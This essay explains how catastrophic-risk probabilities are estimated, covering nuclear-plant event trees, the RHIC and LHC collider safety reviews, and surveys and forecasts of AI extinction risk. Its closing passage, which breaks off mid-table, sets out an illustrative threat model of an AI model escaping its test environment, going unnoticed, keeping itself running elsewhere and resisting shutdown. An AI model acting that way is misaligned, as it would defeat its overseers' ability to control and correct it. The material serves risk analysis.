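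However, that is only true if the analyst's errors about the three inputs are unrelated. If all three sets of records came from unusually well-run plants, for example, the inputs are probably all too low. In the extreme case, where the errors rise and fall together, the error factor really is 27 and the mean is about 37 in 100,000, almost four times the first answer. The output would not show that the analyst had wrongly treated the errors as unrelated. Running a million trials instead of 10,000 would not correct this mistake, because it would reduce only the simulation's random error, which was already small.

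### Common-cause failure

The same mistake can occur in the event tree itself. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million times. But suppose one failure in ten comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a badly written maintenance procedure. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that both fail separately adds less than 1% to that. The cooling system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested, although the figure for each pump was correct.

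Adding a third pump hardly reduces the risk. If the pumps failed independently, it would lower the probability of all of them failing from one in a million to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the probability is still about 1 in 10,000.

The shared fraction is also hard to measure. Even if 14% of pump failures were shared, an operator would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 failures, so a record of 20 failures with none shared doesn't show that common causes can be ignored. To justify the one-in-a-million figure, the operator would have to show that the fraction was well below 1 in 1,000, which would take thousands of recorded failures.

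### Omitted scenarios and wrong models

Monte Carlo simulation varies the numbers on an event tree, but it cannot add a missing branch. If an assessment gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 30 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years but leaves out fires that would cause another 50, the true frequency is outside the interval. Omitting an accident scenario can only make the estimate too low, but a wrong model of an accident can make it too high or too low.

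Physicists have made both kinds of mistake in work they took seriously. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 megatons because they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin could not have included radioactive heating, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

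### The probability that the argument is unsound

These mistakes matter most when the calculated risk is extremely small. Ord and colleagues explain why with a short piece of probability theory. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

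P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

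With the same allowances for error, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would rise by about 1%, and an estimate of 1 in a million would double. Any figure much smaller than that would rise to about 1 in a million. The rule therefore matters little for estimates of a reactor's core-melt frequency but a great deal for claims that an experiment won't destroy the Earth.

Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields to gauge how often apparently solid arguments are flawed. One analysis of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In studies of hospitals, 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong. Neither is a close match for a physics safety review, because the people writing one have more time than a nurse on a ward, and most slips would not make a safe experiment dangerous. Still, it would take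 unusual confidence to put P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, at one in a billion.

They suggest estimating P(A) in three parts: the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Kelvin's theory was inadequate, and so was the Castle Bravo designers' model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

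For most estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. But when a report gives one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any other value would be higher. *Probing the Improbable* notes that the rule also applies to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% still raises the answer to about one in ten million.

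### The safety reviews of RHIC

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might destroy the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways this could happen. The collisions might make a black hole. They might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or they might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until nothing else was left of the Earth.

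The reviewers relied mainly on theory. Gravity in the collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole, and a dangerous strangelet would require four separate conditions, each of which specialists thought unlikely. The reviewers also used evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike objects in space. About 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned for RHIC. Dividing the planned number by the natural one gave a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would destabilize empty space. For strangelets, they pointed to the Moon, which had survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei.

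In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a gap in the argument from the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up. In RHIC two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. They therefore considered the rare collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. This gave a bound on the risk of about two in a billion per year of running RHIC, and they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

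That conclusion doesn't follow. After 500 million years the bound would allow one dangerous strangelet on average, and so a 63% chance of at least one. Kent (2003) made this point in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, and also stressed that a bound is not an estimate. The astronomical evidence shows how large the risk could be without our having noticed, and the true risk might well be zero. But if a laboratory offers the bound alone as reassurance, people should ask whether they would accept a risk that large. For ten years of running, the bound is two in a hundred million, which multiplied by six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought that nobody would have authorized an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

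Jaffe and colleagues had made a worse mistake in the first version of their review, where, according to Kent, they said that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, they removed the phrase, improved the bounds by a factor of ten and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. His own paper misstated their highest bound by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015. These mistakes did not make a strangelet more likely, but they show how often careful people get such numbers wrong.

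The bounds also depended on assumptions about a form of matter that nobody has seen. If strangelets lived longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but not long enough to reach a star, the supernova argument would fail, yet a strangelet made at RHIC might still do damage. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent listed other ways the empirical bounds could fail and noted that these did not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues replied, in effect, that anyone can escape any limit by assuming bad enough physics.

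Dar and colleagues also considered heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller there, which would weaken the bound to roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. But this figure depended heavily on one assumption. They added that the bound would improve by a factor of about 10¹¹ if collisions between iron nuclei were as good at making strangelets as collisions between lead nuclei.

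A gap in the argument about empty space took longer to find. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described it in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They pointed out that observers always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. The survival of the Moon and the stars is safer evidence, because we could have seen them destroyed. But a change in empty space that travels at the speed of light would kill any observers at the moment they could first see it. So the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, by far the smallest number in the RHIC review, rested on the evidence most vulnerable to this objection.

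Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement bound of one in a trillion per year. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier than ours. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent called this a fundamental error, since most of the catastrophes they discussed could not destroy a planet before it existed. He added that they had relied on Jaffe and colleagues' finding that such collisions occur in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators, although its most cautious version gave a factor of only ten.

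### Black holes and the LHC

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law-review history of the dispute, the argument that the LHC would not make a dangerous black hole changed twice in nine years. In 1999, the argument was that gravity was too weak for a collider to make one. Two years later, theorists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. A 2003 CERN study accepted this but argued that the black holes would evaporate at once, through the radiation that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed that radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish it, wrote with a co-author that its existence was still an open question, though he later said that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

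Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that evaporation fails and worked out what would happen. Most such black holes would begin with an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, both of which have survived. A black hole could lose its charge, but the known process for this relies on much the same physics as evaporation, so it would be odd for one to happen without the other.

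Giddings and Mangano then considered the odd case of black holes that are both stable and neutral. The risk from these depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth came to any harm. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case with some margin. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. They concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever" and gave no probability.

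A simpler calculation can reach the same conclusion while leaving out an important process. 4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024), a post on a physics blog, describes a model in which a black hole swallows only what falls into it as it passes through the Earth, and so wouldn't double in size before the stars burned out. The blogger later learned that this model was too simple. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that pull in matter from much farther away, which is how one might grow large.

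CERN's own safety group used their work. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programs on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. The second number adds little to the argument about black holes, because the products of most of those collisions move much faster than those of the LHC. Old white dwarfs and neutron stars are better evidence because they are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Mangano was a member of the group, so its review was not an independent check on his paper.

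*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. In the formula above, 10⁻⁴⁰ and one in a billion give practically the same answer, because the chance of a flaw in the argument dominates in both cases.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster would have to be for the LHC to be an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, already a lot for a physics experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without further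 argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not settle the question.

### The physicists' reply and the missing probability

Ellis and colleagues partly answered this by writing that their method was empirical and so could be extended to other exotic phenomena that might cause concern. An argument based on the survival of stars doesn't depend on Hawking's theory, which could be wrong. It also doesn't require knowing exactly what a collision makes, because cosmic rays would have made it too.

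This is a strong reply, but evidence from cosmic rays still requires some theory. To use it for a new particle, physicists must show that the particle would stop inside a star, which requires knowing roughly how it behaves. They can skip this step for a change in empty space, because the speed of the colliding particles doesn't matter there, but that is also the case in which our own survival is poor evidence. The reasoning also doesn't automatically apply to a more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

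Giddings and Mangano's layered argument is a better defense against unknown errors. Each layer assumes that the one before it has failed, and Ord and colleagues praised it for that reason. As with the two pumps, the benefit depends on whether the failures are related. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Kent had raised the possibility of shared flaws for RHIC, where the limits from astronomy used some of the same theory as the arguments they were supposed to back up.

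Outsiders have difficulty judging how likely a flaw is. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, claimed that black holes that evaporate slowly could still be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano responded in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that his scenario was inconsistent and that their limits would cover it anyway. Plaga answered their objections one by one and kept his conclusion. Very few people could tell who was right without redoing the physics.

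P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate. A flawed safety argument usually has a true conclusion, as in the blogger's black hole example. Most flaws would leave other reasons to expect safety, and a physicist might fairly say that even without the published arguments, a disaster would require many unlikely things to be true. That could justify a value far below 0.15%. But this reasoning is itself an argument with its own chance of being wrong, so the estimate eventually depends on someone's judgement.

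The expected number of deaths depends heavily on the value chosen for P(X|not A). With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the LHC's expected death toll is 650 if P(X|not A) is 1 in 1,000, but less than a millionth of a death if it is one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea of the right value. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to work on it before the LHC went ahead, though they expected CERN to proceed without one.

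## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

AI researchers have given thousands of probabilities for AI catastrophe, while the physicists who reviewed the LHC's safety published no probability of disaster. Researchers gave nearly all of the AI estimates because someone asked them for one, though a few instead build models that split the risk into steps.

### Individual estimates

In early September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Other researchers' personal estimates then drew much attention. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly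 of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

It is hard to say which of the three is the most pessimistic. Irving's 50% could cover five years or five centuries. Williams's 70% depends on a condition he may think unlikely. For example, someone who gives 70% if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 40%.

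Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's Czech article on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and acknowledges that the interviewees are not representative. Safety team members are over-represented, and most who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say.

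### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can find in a defined group. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% of them (2,778 people) took part.

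Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| What AI might cause | Answers | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", from future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same outcome, from human inability to control advanced AI systems | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

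The middle question covers only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the general question. Its median was nevertheless twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random and the samples were large, so the groups should have been similar. The median exaggerates the difference because few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so it jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or higher.

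Grace and colleagues also asked all participants a more general question: assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, how likely is each of five long-run outcomes for humanity? Participants had to divide 100% among the five. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. On this question, 38% of participants gave the worst outcome at least 10%, fewer than on any of the three direct questions. Having to divide the probability among five outcomes may have made them more careful.

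AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

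The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less. Across all three wordings, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5% while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Someone who looked only at the medians would conclude that nothing changed in 2023 and that researchers became twice as worried in 2024.

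The general question doesn't specify a time frame, and it combines extinction with disempowerment, which everybody might survive. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the project draws its sample.

### Objections to the surveys

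O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that the 2023 survey's framing undermines its findings. They object that the survey treats AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing and discussed effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

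Grace replied to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Few can have left in protest, because about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Half of the participants considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

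Her best evidence comes from participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI, and their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result. It also weakens the case for treating the result as expert knowledge, because these participants had barely considered the subject.

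None of this shows how the 85% who did not reply would have answered. In 2023, 42% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. If 52% of non-respondents had done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%, so a fairly small difference between the two groups could change the headline figure. But even if every non-respondent had answered zero, almost 9% of everyone invited would still have given a probability of at least 5%.

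O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in the summer of 2024. They invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on an online preprint archive and analysed 4,260 responses. They give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives it as 4%, counting only people whose answers were analysed. By that stricter method, AI Impacts' own 2024 round would have a rate of about 8%. That round was smaller than both O'Donovan's survey and AI Impacts' 2023 round, so AI Impacts is wrong to call it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

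O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of them may have been thinking of extinction.

The 3% and AI Impacts' 10% are compatible, because an open question shows what people think about unprompted and reveals little about the probability they would give if asked. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity at some unspecified time and still worry more about fraud this year. In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' own participants thought that AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

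### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits people who are good at forecasting as well as people who know about AI. Its tournament of 2022 included 88 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions. It also included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks and 15 people who study existential risk in general. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the results:

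| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both were lower than most of the medians from AI Impacts, but the tournament's question was narrower. It had a deadline and left out disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 1% in the tournament and 10% to AI Impacts without contradiction.

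The intervals in the last column show how much the group's median might have changed if a slightly different set of people had taken part. They are not bounds on the risk. They come from bootstrapping, in which an analyst repeatedly draws random samples from the actual answers, recalculates the median each time, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. If a million superforecasters had all answered 0.38%, the interval would have zero width, but the chance of extinction would be no less uncertain.

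How a question is asked can affect estimates even more than who is asked. FRI also asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, and gave some of them examples of the odds of very unlikely events. Their answers were lower than those of people who answered in another format by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' technical training makes them less susceptible to such effects, which is plausible, but their survey did not test it. They did find that participants who had thought more about AI risk, and so should have had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

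The institute now runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and compares its forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. This third definition of the harm is broader than extinction, since about 800 million deaths would be enough, but it excludes a peaceful loss of human control, which AI Impacts would count.

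People can check the answers to most of the panel's questions within a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. All three groups expected 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026. They disagreed much more about when models would reach 8 hours, with medians of 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Forecasters can agree about the next eight months and still differ widely about the next decade, so a good short-term record will not always show whose long-term forecast to trust.

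Even a careful organisation can misreport the question it asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had in fact asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected that the experts had not been asked for the probability it gave.

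### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland used a more structured method, the Delphi study, in which specialists answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who judged 24 risks from AI. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks, assuming business as usual.

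That looks far more alarming than anything from AI Impacts, but "catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A very large hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage without threatening a country's survival, let alone humanity's. It would also be hard to tell in 2030 whether the damage to democracy had been civilisation-scale and whether AI had caused it.

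The separate risks are difficult to combine. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the probabilities for five of them:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| An AI arms race | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

If these five risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. If they were five descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 21.5%. The true figure should be somewhere between the two, because the categories overlap. For example, an arms race might lead a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which somebody then uses for a cyberattack, and that one event could count in three categories. The study is useful for ranking the risks but does not give a total probability.

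The experts also estimated the probabilities with cost-effective mitigation in place. All the probabilities were lower, though five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These figures are probably more useful to a policymaker than the first set, since they are about what action might achieve. They depend on the same judgements, plus further ones about whether the mitigation would work.

The study has no response rate comparable to those of the surveys, because the researchers assembled a panel instead of sampling a defined population. The panel was broad, with 272 members from 37 countries who worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. But people who agree to three rounds of questions about AI risks may take those risks more seriously than colleagues who decline.

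### What an elicitation protocol adds to a poll

A poll collects whatever number a person thinks of when asked. In expert elicitation, the organisers try to find out whether the person has a considered view and what it is based on. They define the event so that people could later agree on whether it happened, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and record the reasons. They also decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

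Breaking the question into parts is often the most useful step. Suppose an expert says that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asks for the chance that AI will surpass human abilities by then (80%), the chance that such a system would resist human control (30%), and the chance that people would fail to stop it before it killed everyone (50%). These invented answers multiply to 12%, so the expert has to change either the 5% or one of the parts. The expert's explanation for the change will reveal more about the disagreement with other experts than the original number could.

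AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and varies the wording to see how much the answers change. The Delphi researchers defined even the less technical terms. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they divided "responsibility" for a risk into obligation, capability and causal influence, so that two experts who named the same organisation would mean roughly the same thing.

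Some protocols also include seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. This works best when the seed questions resemble the real one. An engineer who can estimate how often one kind of valve fails can probably do the same for another. No comparable seed questions exist for extinction. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores, for example, requires rather different skills from judging whether humanity could recover control of a hostile machine.

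Experts who discuss their reasons with one another may correct their mistakes, but they may also drift towards the most confident person in the group. Anonymity, as in the Delphi study, reduces the pressure to conform. It cannot remove errors that the whole group shares from the start, so agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than it looks.

Declining to give a number is also a legitimate answer, but results usually omit it. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for catastrophe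 very weak, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate. A median of the stated numbers would leave out the third group and so overstate how many experts think the question can be answered.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. Another common method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For *n* experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the geometric mean of the odds is

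pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their product is 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and its fifth root is 0.0358. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds (0.0358 / 1.0358) converts them back into a probability of 3.5%.

The methods respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme position:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
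|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 5% | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The mean barely changes if a sceptic answers one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, but it rises sharply when a pessimist moves from 50% to 90%. The geometric mean of odds changes in both cases, and a single answer of exactly zero reduces it to zero regardless of the other answers. The median stays the same in both cases, which makes it less sensitive to eccentric answers but also discards information about how strongly people disagree.

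The mean is the right choice if exactly one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. In that case, it follows from the same rule of probability that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that, if new evidence doubles all five experts' odds of catastrophe, the result is the same whether they update before or after their answers are pooled. The mean gives 19.3% if they update first, but 23.4% if their answers are pooled first and the pooled odds are then doubled.

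Neither argument is decisive, because experts' views are not rival theories of which one must be true, and experts do not each have separate evidence of equal quality. Organisers should choose according to what the number is for, and do so before they see the answers. Publishing the answers also helps. AI Impacts has done so for its 2023 survey, and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code that anyone can use to analyse the data differently.

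None of the pooling rules can correct a mistake that the experts share. If the errors of any two experts have an average correlation of ρ, the mean of *n* answers is only as reliable as the mean of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,489 researchers who answered the extinction questions in 2024 would count as about ten. Another million would not help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. The researchers have read many of the same papers and heard many of the same arguments, so a correlation of 0.1 does not seem high.

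*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' general question. The paper warns that these answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including the published surveys of experts. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, the 241 answers would carry about as much information as two independent ones. Citing the models' 10% as support for the surveyed experts' 10% might therefore count the experts' answers twice.

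### Models that break the risk into parts

Since 2025, researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, built Monte Carlo models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and modeled how people might lose control of an AI system. Unlike a survey median, these models show which assumption affects the result most.

Cyberattacks are the easiest case to model, because criminals commit many of them and some of the victims report their losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups can carry out a certain kind of attack. Each tries four times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $2 million on average. The expected loss is $20 million a year. An analyst then estimates what AI assistance would change:

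| Input | Without AI | With AI | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 50 | 150 | Judgement about who lacks only the skill |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | Judgement, with some help from timed tests |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | Tests of models on simulated networks, adjusted by judgement |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2 million | Reported losses, assumed unchanged |
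| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $144 million | Calculation |

Figures for attacks without AI could come largely from records, although victims often don't report attacks and nobody has a complete list of criminal groups. Estimates of how much AI increases the risk rely mostly on judgement. Tests can show that a model completes part of an attack in a laboratory, but somebody has to judge how much that would help a real criminal against a defender who may also be using AI.

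If each of the three changed inputs has an error factor of 2, the overall increase has a median of 7.2 times. Its 90% interval is about 2 to 24 times if the errors are unrelated. If they rise and fall together, the interval widens to between 0.9 and 58 times, and the analyst can no longer rule out that AI makes no difference. Related errors are likely when the same experts supply all three judgements, because someone who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will tend to do so each time.

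Estimates for biological weapons rely more on judgement, because there have been few attacks from which to take a starting rate. One input comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests how feasible AI models' laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens are. NDTV Profit reports that the score for bacteria passed the institute's threshold of five on a ten-point scale in 2025 and was close to nine by 2026. An analyst could use this as evidence that a model's instructions would be technically sound. The analyst would still have to ask experts how many people would try to follow them, and what share would succeed in a real laboratory without anyone noticing.

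For loss of control, analysts can use a bowtie, a diagram that puts one dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The left half is in effect a fault tree and the right half an event tree, with the safeguards marked on both sides. If the central event is that a model escapes from the environment in which its developer is testing it, the right half might look like this, again with invented values:

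| Step, given that the steps above have happened | Value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes | 2 per year | Incident reports |
| The developer doesn't notice in time | 0.1 | Incident reports and drills |
| The model can keep itself running elsewhere | 0.05 | Tests in simplified settings |
| Nobody manages to shut it down | 0.02 | Judgement |
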